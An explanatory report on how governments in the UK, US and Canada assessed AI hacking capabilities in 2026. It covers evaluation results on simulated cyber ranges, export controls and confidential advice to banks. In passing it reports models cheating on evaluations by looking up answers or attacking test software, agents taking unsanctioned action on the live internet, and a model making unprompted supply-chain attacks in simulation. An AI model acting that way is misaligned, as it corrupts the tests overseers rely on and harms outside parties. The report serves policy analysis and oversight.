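# How governments assess sudden advances in frontier AI, and who decides whether a model is restricted

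## Background: models, public bodies and the events of 2026

The company that trains an AI model is the first to learn what the model can do. Governments find out later, mostly from the company, and often after it has already chosen how to handle a dangerous ability. Officials must then decide whether to believe the claim, whom to warn and whether to act themselves. Several governments faced these decisions about AI hacking abilities in 2026.

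The first case began on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic held the model back because of its skill at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By then, many of the company's partners had been using the model for several weeks and the company was already talking to US officials about it, but most other people had to rely on Anthropic's account.

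The developer's claims were hard to assess because a developer knows its own model better than anybody but also gains from a reputation for building powerful ones. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reported that supporters thought Anthropic unusually responsible, while critics suspected marketing and recalled that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model on similar grounds in 2019. Within days, while the dispute continued, the Bank of England, the Treasury and other British bodies had begun urgent talks about the risk to banks. In Washington, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly called in the heads of the major banks.

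### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so the dangerous ability comes with the abilities customers pay for. Other models also catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the hacking ability of frontier models with that of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the recent gap holds, keeping a frontier model from the public would delay public access to similar hacking ability by only months.

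A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is clearly larger than the recent trend predicted. Whether Mythos Preview was one depends partly on which trend you pick. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that close observers had little reason for surprise, because the model was about on trend for its size and the computing power used to train it. Capabilities can still jump relative to the trend over time if a company trains a bigger model sooner than people expected, and a bank with unpatched software has to worry about how soon they arrive. The answer also depends on the test. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's researchers found continued improvement on isolated hacking tasks but a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

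Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model by someone outside the company before the company offers it to the public. In the United States, a small body in the Commerce Department, long named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre), does this work. In May 2026 the centre, then using the initials CAISI, said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model is able to do, rather than only what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

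Safeguards are measures to stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that preventing every broad jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

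Restricted release means giving a model to chosen users instead of the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. It started with eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A developer can give more users access later. On 6 October Anthropic announced that security professionals could apply for three tiers of access to its strongest models.

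A company safety policy is a set of rules that a developer writes and publishes about which capabilities require which protections. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The developer also decides when a model has triggered the rules and can amend them.

### The public bodies

Seven public bodies come up repeatedly in the events of 2026. Four work mainly on AI, and the other three are older and deal with cyber defence or bank supervision.

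| Body | What it does | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK AI Security Institute) | Tests frontier models and researches ways to reduce their risks | The UK science secretary, as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| NCSC (UK National Cyber Security Centre) | Advises government, business and the public on cyber defence and helps with serious attacks | The foreign secretary, through the signals intelligence agency GCHQ |
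| The Canadian institute (Canadian AI Safety Institute) | Carries out and funds research on the risks of advanced AI | The federal department for innovation and industry |
| Cyber Centre (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security) | Gives advice on cyber defence and helps protect federal systems | The defence minister, through Canada's signals intelligence agency |
| OSFI (Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions) | Supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers | Parliament, through the finance minister |
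| The US centre | Tests frontier models for national security risks and acts as the industry's main contact in government | The Commerce Department, and lately also the White House |
| EU AI Office | Supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, of which it is part |

The Canadian institute and the US centre long shared the initials CAISI, which is a good reason to avoid them.

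These bodies have different powers. AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill. OSFI can press a bank to prepare for AI-assisted attacks but has no authority over the models themselves. The EU's AI Act grants the strongest formal powers, allowing the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict its supply in the European market.

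The US centre's reporting line became less clear during the autumn. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name is consistent with a presidential order of 29 September, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials then described an informal reporting line to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics could alter the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and money.

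The centre also has a role in a voluntary White House framework for testing models before release, but outsiders cannot tell how large that role is. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on 4 August that the White House had declared the framework final without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that nobody outside could answer, including which models the framework covers.

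### Measuring, judging, warning and restricting

Accounts of these events often conflate measuring a capability, judging the risk, warning the public and restricting the model. These tasks require different evidence, and different people usually perform them.

Measuring a capability means finding out what a model does under known conditions. AISI's researchers gave Mythos Preview access to simulated networks and directed it to attack them. The networks had no active defenders, so the researchers wrote that they could not say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

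Judging a model's risk means estimating how much harm it is likely to cause outside the laboratory. That requires facts a hacking test does not supply: who can get hold of the model, how well the likely targets protect themselves, and what attackers can already do with other tools. It is easy to mistake a test result for a judgement of risk. Stephenson Harwood, for instance, said AISI's evaluation had "debunked extreme fears" about Mythos Preview. The evaluation did not support that claim, because AISI had left open whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

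People can also agree on a measurement but disagree about the risk. In June the US government acted on a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak got the model to find software flaws, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same ones. They disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

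A public warning is meant to help potential victims protect themselves, and it does not restrict the model. The British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) gave one on 15 April in *AI cyber threats*, which told business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that once required rare expertise. A government can give such a warning before it knows how large the risk is, because most of the advice, such as installing updates and controlling who has access, is sound anyway. It can also warn a few people privately, as the US financial authorities reportedly did with the banks.

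Restricting a model means limiting who may use it, and either a company or a government can do it. Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview. The US government restricted Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 through an export-control order, which came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Government requests can have much the same effect as orders. The White House refused to let Anthropic admit more companies to Project Glasswing, and Anthropic complied, although the commentator thezvi doubted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the refusal had a clear legal basis. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

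### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Some press accounts use the name "Mythos" without distinguishing Mythos Preview from Mythos 5. Mythos Preview is the April model that Anthropic gave only to Glasswing participants. On 9 June the company launched a newer model under two names. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and at launch only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

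The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. Three days later, Hoefer wrote that a jailbreak of Mythos had triggered the order, whereas Anthropic said the jailbreak was of Fable 5. The difference affects which evidence is relevant, because AISI's April results describe how Mythos Preview performed when directed to attack and cannot show how well Fable 5's safeguards hold.

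### Timeline, April to early December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to participants in Project Glasswing.
- 15 April: UK ministers publish an open letter to business leaders on AI cyber threats.
- 5 May: The US centre announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: President Trump issues Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security.
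- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: The US government puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- 30 June: The controls end, and Fable 5 returns the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records.
- 3 August: The White House declares its voluntary testing framework final but does not publish it.
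- September: News emerges that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training.
- 29 September: Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House on frontier models.
- 22 October: Governments and companies shut down websites after AI models find critical flaws in the programming language PHP.
- 30 November: The UK government publishes a letter from AISI on growing AI risks, and 10 Downing Street, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announces a Cabinet committee on AI.

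## Government laboratory tests of a new model

Only people with access to Mythos Preview could check Anthropic's claims about it. AISI had access and published its results in April. Its researchers gave the model short hacking puzzles and then a long simulated attack on a company network, because a model can have all the skills of an intruder and still fail to combine them.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

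In a capture-the-flag task, a model must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. Marking is simple because the submitted string is either right or wrong. Most tasks focus on one skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or reverse engineering (working out how a program works without seeing its source code).

AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down 70 of its 96 tasks by level. Eighteen are for technical people who know little about security, such as data analysts. Twenty-five are for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten.

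The model works on these tasks as an agent, meaning that software runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which the model uses to write its next command. AISI limits the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each run, which roughly limits how long the model can work. Mythos Preview had five runs at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

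The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025, and AISI had placed the best models of 2023 at apprentice level. The 73% is less precise than it looks because AISI has fewer tasks at expert level than at any other, and five runs at one task show fairly well how reliably the model solves it but give little evidence about other tasks.

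### The simulated company network

A real intrusion can take dozens of steps, and an attacker who gets stuck on one may get no further. AISI therefore tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can safely try a multi-step attack. The main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines spread over four sections of a corporate network, and the model starts with access to the network.

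*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse engineer software. The full route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the range's original set-up, the agent had Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

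AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 came mostly from its three complete runs. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the complete runs account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged around 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 completed.

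The model failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### A newer version, and how much ten runs can prove

In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the model saved later in its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

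Anthropic's partners seem to have had the stronger version from the start. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identifies it in its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) as the version that Project Glasswing participants received on 7 April. If so, AISI's first figures understated the capabilities of the model that dozens of organisations were already using.

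Going from three completions to six sounds like a doubling, but ten runs are very few. Suppose each version has some fixed chance of finishing the range on any attempt. A Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which chances fit reasonably well with the observed count. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

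(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is (0.49 ± 0.34)/1.38, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, it is (0.79 ± 0.36)/1.38, or about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% is well within both intervals.

Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to calculate how often luck alone would produce such a split. Nine of the twenty runs across both versions succeeded. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

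The six completions would not by themselves establish that the newer Mythos version is a real improvement, but other evidence makes it likely. Epoch AI reports that every other model scored 0 of 10 on Cooling Tower. If that includes the earlier Mythos version, and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would fall to the newer one by chance only about one time in ten. Epoch AI also found that the earlier version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tests, whereas the April version was clearly ahead on newer and harder ones.

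### The time-horizon trend

AISI compares models' time horizons to measure how fast the field is moving, which a single model's score can't show. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI gives every model the same 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones.

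In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The revision raises the yearly growth factor from about 2.8 to about 5.9. A 16-minute horizon would grow in two years to a little over two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

The February estimate came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both models performed well above the estimated trend. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated break from that trend or the start of a faster one.

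Other groups get broadly similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering results of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus put the figure for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024. When AISI left out any single model, its own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, all three groups use the same basic method, so their agreement is weak evidence that human task time is a good measure of difficulty.

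The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small token budget. When a model passes every task, testers can tell that its time horizon is long but can't reliably estimate how long. AISI's trend therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview was ahead of schedule, but not a precise figure for how far ahead.

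The trend also depends on how many tokens AISI lets the models use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three, though AISI measured it on a different set of models.

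### Epoch AI's review

To estimate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

That is decent evidence of a capability jump, but it isn't fully independent of AISI's evidence, because the index includes AISI's own capture-the-flag and cyber range scores. It also includes several results that developers reported about their own models. The index tracks progress by date rather than by model size, so it doesn't contradict Dean Ball's point that Mythos Preview was about on trend for its size.

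The review usefully distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, where the model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploitation.

Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's gains in finding software flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of usage credits to Project Glasswing, so people were searching far harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier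 AI tools had.

A test by the security company XBOW is evidence against a jump. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in the test. But XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. The thousands of flaws that Anthropic publicised in April are therefore weaker evidence of a jump than the lesser-known results on exploiting flaws.

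### Published tests by the US centre

The US government was testing Mythos Preview by May, according to The Decoder. The US centre has published tests of other models but does not appear to have published any results for this one. AISI says the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

The most relevant joint work by CAISI and AISI in 2026 was an assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download from late July. They reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target,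 whereas the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The table gives the published completion counts for The Last Ones, with the Wilson interval for each.

| Model | Results published | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
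| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The interval for Kimi K3 overlaps heavily with the one for the first version of Mythos Preview, so the completion counts don't establish a difference between the two models. The step averages and ExploitBench are much stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the leading models. Still, Kimi K3, which was meant for free download, finished the same simulated attack only about three months after AISI first saw any model do so. Its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

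### The limits of the tests

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software. Setting off alarms also carries no penalty for the model, whereas a real intruder who sets one off may lose access within minutes.

A penalty for failed attempts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and an attacker can try ten times against the same target without consequences, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. Tests on the range can't show which case is closer to the truth for a given company.

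Token limits can cause tests to understate a model's abilities. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million token limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with more. In AISI's tests, no model completed the attack test The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have told its government that the attack was beyond current AI.

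A model can also reach the right answer by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that runs the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The US centre, writing as CAISI, had already found that GPT-5 looked up answers online in three instances on a public set of 40 puzzles.

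AISI's staff check the records of runs by hand to keep such shortcuts out of published scores. To the best of their knowledge, none has affected a published score, but they expect this checking to get harder as models improve. The tests can also pose risks to outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet during a test in July, although AISI found no resulting harm.

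All the scores above measure what a model can do when told to attack. A different kind of test is needed to see what it does unprompted. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

### The harder range of December 2026

AISI said in April that it needed ranges with better defences, because undefended ones would soon stop distinguishing the best models from the rest. On 1 December it published results from a range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range to date. Unlike The Last Ones, a range whose builders arranged flaws into a path for the model to find, Zero Energy has no planned path, so nobody knew beforehand whether there was a way in.

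The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and protective software on the machines. The models started without login details. Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part, which would give them control of its Windows machines.

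Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Small samples are much less of a problem here than in the spring because the results are so lopsided. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is about 76% to 100%.

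To get in, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier ranges. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, which had taken five months to build. If the people who design the tests can be that wrong about the next few months, governments should be wary of any plan that depends on knowing when a given ability will arrive.

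Zero Energy addressed only some of the objections to The Last Ones. Its protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get in.

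Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. That judgement draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many real networks are protected, which tests on a simulated range cannot provide.

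### What a minister can learn from a test

Such a test can give a minister reason to believe or doubt the developer. After AISI's April results, the British government no longer had to rely on Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack by itself. Repeating the test on other models also gives a rough idea of how long the ability will stay rare.

Successes are more informative than failures, because a model that completes a range has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, while a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too early or had an old version. An official who read in April that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower might have worried less about industrial systems, but by May that result was no longer reassuring. Before relying on a failure, a minister should ask which version the testers used and whether its scores had stopped rising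 as they gave it more tokens.

These tests do not establish how much harm a model is likely to cause, because that depends on attackers and targets outside the laboratory. AISI also switches the safeguards off for these tests. On Zero Energy, it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, even though a criminal with some skill has no reason to leave all the work to them.

A test score alone can't determine whether a company should release a model. The decision also depends on how much defenders would gain from it, what attackers can already get elsewhere, and how much risk the public should have to bear, which is a political question. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public.

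## Confidential advice inside government and how it became public

Government officials have to work out what a new model means for a minister or a bank. In 2026 they did much of this work in private, and the public learned of it late or only in part. Their advice took five main forms.

| Form | Who writes it | Who reads or hears it | How it can become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing note | Civil servants | A minister, prime minister or senior official | Someone requests it under a freedom of information law; Canada also publishes titles |
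| Prepared answer | Civil servants | A minister who expects questions in parliament | The minister uses it, or the department publishes it later |
| Regulator's bulletin | The regulator's staff | Executives at the firms it supervises | Someone requests or leaks it, or the regulator posts it |
| Closed meeting | Often nobody, apart from private notes | The people in the room | Journalists hear of it, or a spokesperson confirms it |
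| Expert body's letter | The body's directors | The head of government | The government decides to publish it |

How a document became public affects how to read it. A government that chooses to publish a letter probably expects publication to help its case, whereas a journalist's request can lead to the release of a document that officials would rather have kept private.

### Meetings with the banks

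In early April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave the first advice orally. They called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them about the cyber risks of Anthropic's new model, according to Reuters' *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*.

Canadian bankers met their own authorities shortly afterwards. *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group discussed Mythos on 10 April, three days after Anthropic announced it. The Bank of Canada runs this group, whose members include the finance department and the major banks. A Bank of Canada spokesperson confirmed the meeting, but his written statement mentioned only "developments regarding cyber-related events".

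These meetings are good evidence that officials thought the matter urgent, but poor evidence of how likely they thought an attack was. Even an official who gave Anthropic's claims a one-in-ten chance of being right might reasonably have called a meeting, because it takes very little effort compared with the harm a successful attack on a major bank would do.

It is also unclear how much officials knew beyond what Anthropic had told them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 13 April that his officials would meet the company that evening and he would meet its leaders the next day. Meeting the company was a sensible way to learn about the model, but it left Canada relying on the developer's account.

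On 21 April, a Canadian senator cited news of the American meeting while pressing the public safety minister to say what he was doing about Mythos (Senate of Canada, *Question Period*, 2026). By July, The Next Web's *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* was reporting similar moves by the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and an Australian regulator. If these authorities were partly reacting to one another, they had less independent evidence than the number of worried governments suggests.

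### The Canadian regulator's email

On 29 April OSFI, which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, emailed those firms' chief technology, information security and risk officers. It warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that a bank would have less time to fix a flaw before an attacker used it.

The public did not learn of the email for more than ten weeks. Reuters asked for it under Canada's Access to Information Act and received a copy with much of the text blacked out. Reuters sent OSFI questions in early July and published its story on 13 July. OSFI posted a bulletin about AI on its website the same day.

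That bulletin, OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a poor substitute for the email because it names no model and deals mostly with the risks of banks' own use of AI, such as false outputs, leaked data and software agents with too much access. McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* (2026) says the bulletin almost certainly covers models like Mythos, but a reader of the bulletin could easily miss that OSFI had warned the banks about one model in particular.

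Another document on OSFI's website, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is much closer to the email. It is dated April 2026, names Mythos Preview, and opens with the claim that recent advances "significantly compress the timeframe to respond to risks". In the email, OSFI had likewise described its text as a bulletin of sound practices based on existing guidance. The two are probably versions of the same advice. If so, most of what the government blacked out is now public. The document's date does not show when OSFI published it.

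In the April bulletin, OSFI advised firms to install software fixes faster and to keep an up-to-date list of the systems their critical operations depend on. If a firm couldn't fix a flaw at once, it could divide its network so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the others. OSFI also suggested using AI to detect attacks, and warned that firms without it could fall behind attackers who had it.

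OSFI recognised that faster fixing could itself cause the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Every update can break something, so frequent updates raise the risk of outages. Suppliers may also struggle to keep their services running while they make so many changes, and banks share many of the same suppliers.

OSFI listed steps that firms "can consider" and linked them to guidelines they already had to follow on technology, suppliers and keeping operations running. It did not estimate how likely an attack was or order any new measures. This approach let the regulator act while Mythos Preview's abilities were still disputed.

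The bulletin also suggests how British test findings reached Canadian banks. OSFI listed AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview among its related links. But the bulletin's own text said the model can find flaws, combine them and produce attacks "at machine speed", and left out AISI's caveat that the simulated networks had no active defenders. An executive who read only the bulletin would have had a stronger impression of the model than the test supported.

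When Reuters asked about the email, OSFI replied that it takes a "technology-neutral" approach and looks at how firms manage risks rather than at the technology itself. That approach fits its powers but doesn't explain why the warning had to be private. The British ministers Kendall and Jarvis had sent business leaders an open letter on the same threat two weeks earlier, and little in OSFI's April bulletin looks sensitive.

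The Next Web implied that the questions from Reuters prompted OSFI to publish in July. The questions may well have affected the date, but staff had probably started the July bulletin before they arrived, because it is long and ties its advice to specific principles in OSFI's guidelines. OSFI has since been more open about the subject. It scheduled an industry session on frontier AI threats with the head of the Cyber Centre, and on 8 October OSFI (2026) released a public risk update focused on frontier AI.

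### What Canadian ministers were ready to say

Canadian ministers use Question Period notes to answer questions in Parliament. In each note, officials provide a question the minister may face, a suggested answer, and background for follow-up questions. They prepare similar material for committee hearings. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), the AI minister's binder for a December 2025 hearing, paired a question about research leadership with a list of "key messages".

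*Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), a note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dated 8 June, gives an idea of the government's public line two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It suggests an answer to the question of how Canada will secure its advantage in AI and ensure that people develop and use it responsibly. The answer begins "Canada is seizing its AI moment" and then promotes the national AI strategy that the government had launched four days earlier.

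Officials added several pages of background, mostly on spending, computing centres and support for Canadian companies. They did not mention Mythos, Anthropic or the warning that OSFI had sent to the banks less than six weeks earlier. The closest they came was a promise of another $50 million for the Canadian institute, partly to track emerging risks and evaluate models.

Officials wrote the note to answer a question about economic advantage, and they may have written another note about cyber threats, so this one does not show that the government was ignoring Mythos. The Access to Information Act requires departments to publish only the notes in use on the last day the House of Commons sits in June and in December. If officials wrote an answer about Mythos in April and dropped it by June, they never had to publish it.

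An earlier note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), is dated 15 September 2025 but describes projects that began that November, so officials must have updated it later. According to the note, the Canadian institute had started 13 projects for the government, including work on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. None of the examples given was a test of a frontier model's hacking ability, which may help explain why OSFI referred banks to a British test.

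A live exchange in the Senate on 21 April was more revealing than the prepared answer. A senator asked the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, whether he had talked to Anthropic about including Canada in Project Glasswing. He replied that he was "not directly involved with it right now" but had no doubt the intelligence agencies were working on it. When the senator asked what he himself was doing, he described discussions among ministers and admitted he couldn't say the government had the answers yet.

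His reply is decent evidence that the minister responsible for public safety had no detailed plan to describe two weeks after the announcement, but weak evidence about the intelligence agencies, which may have known more than he did or more than he could say. By July, the government said it had access to Glasswing, according to Reuters. It remains unclear how the government got that access and which officials decided to seek it.

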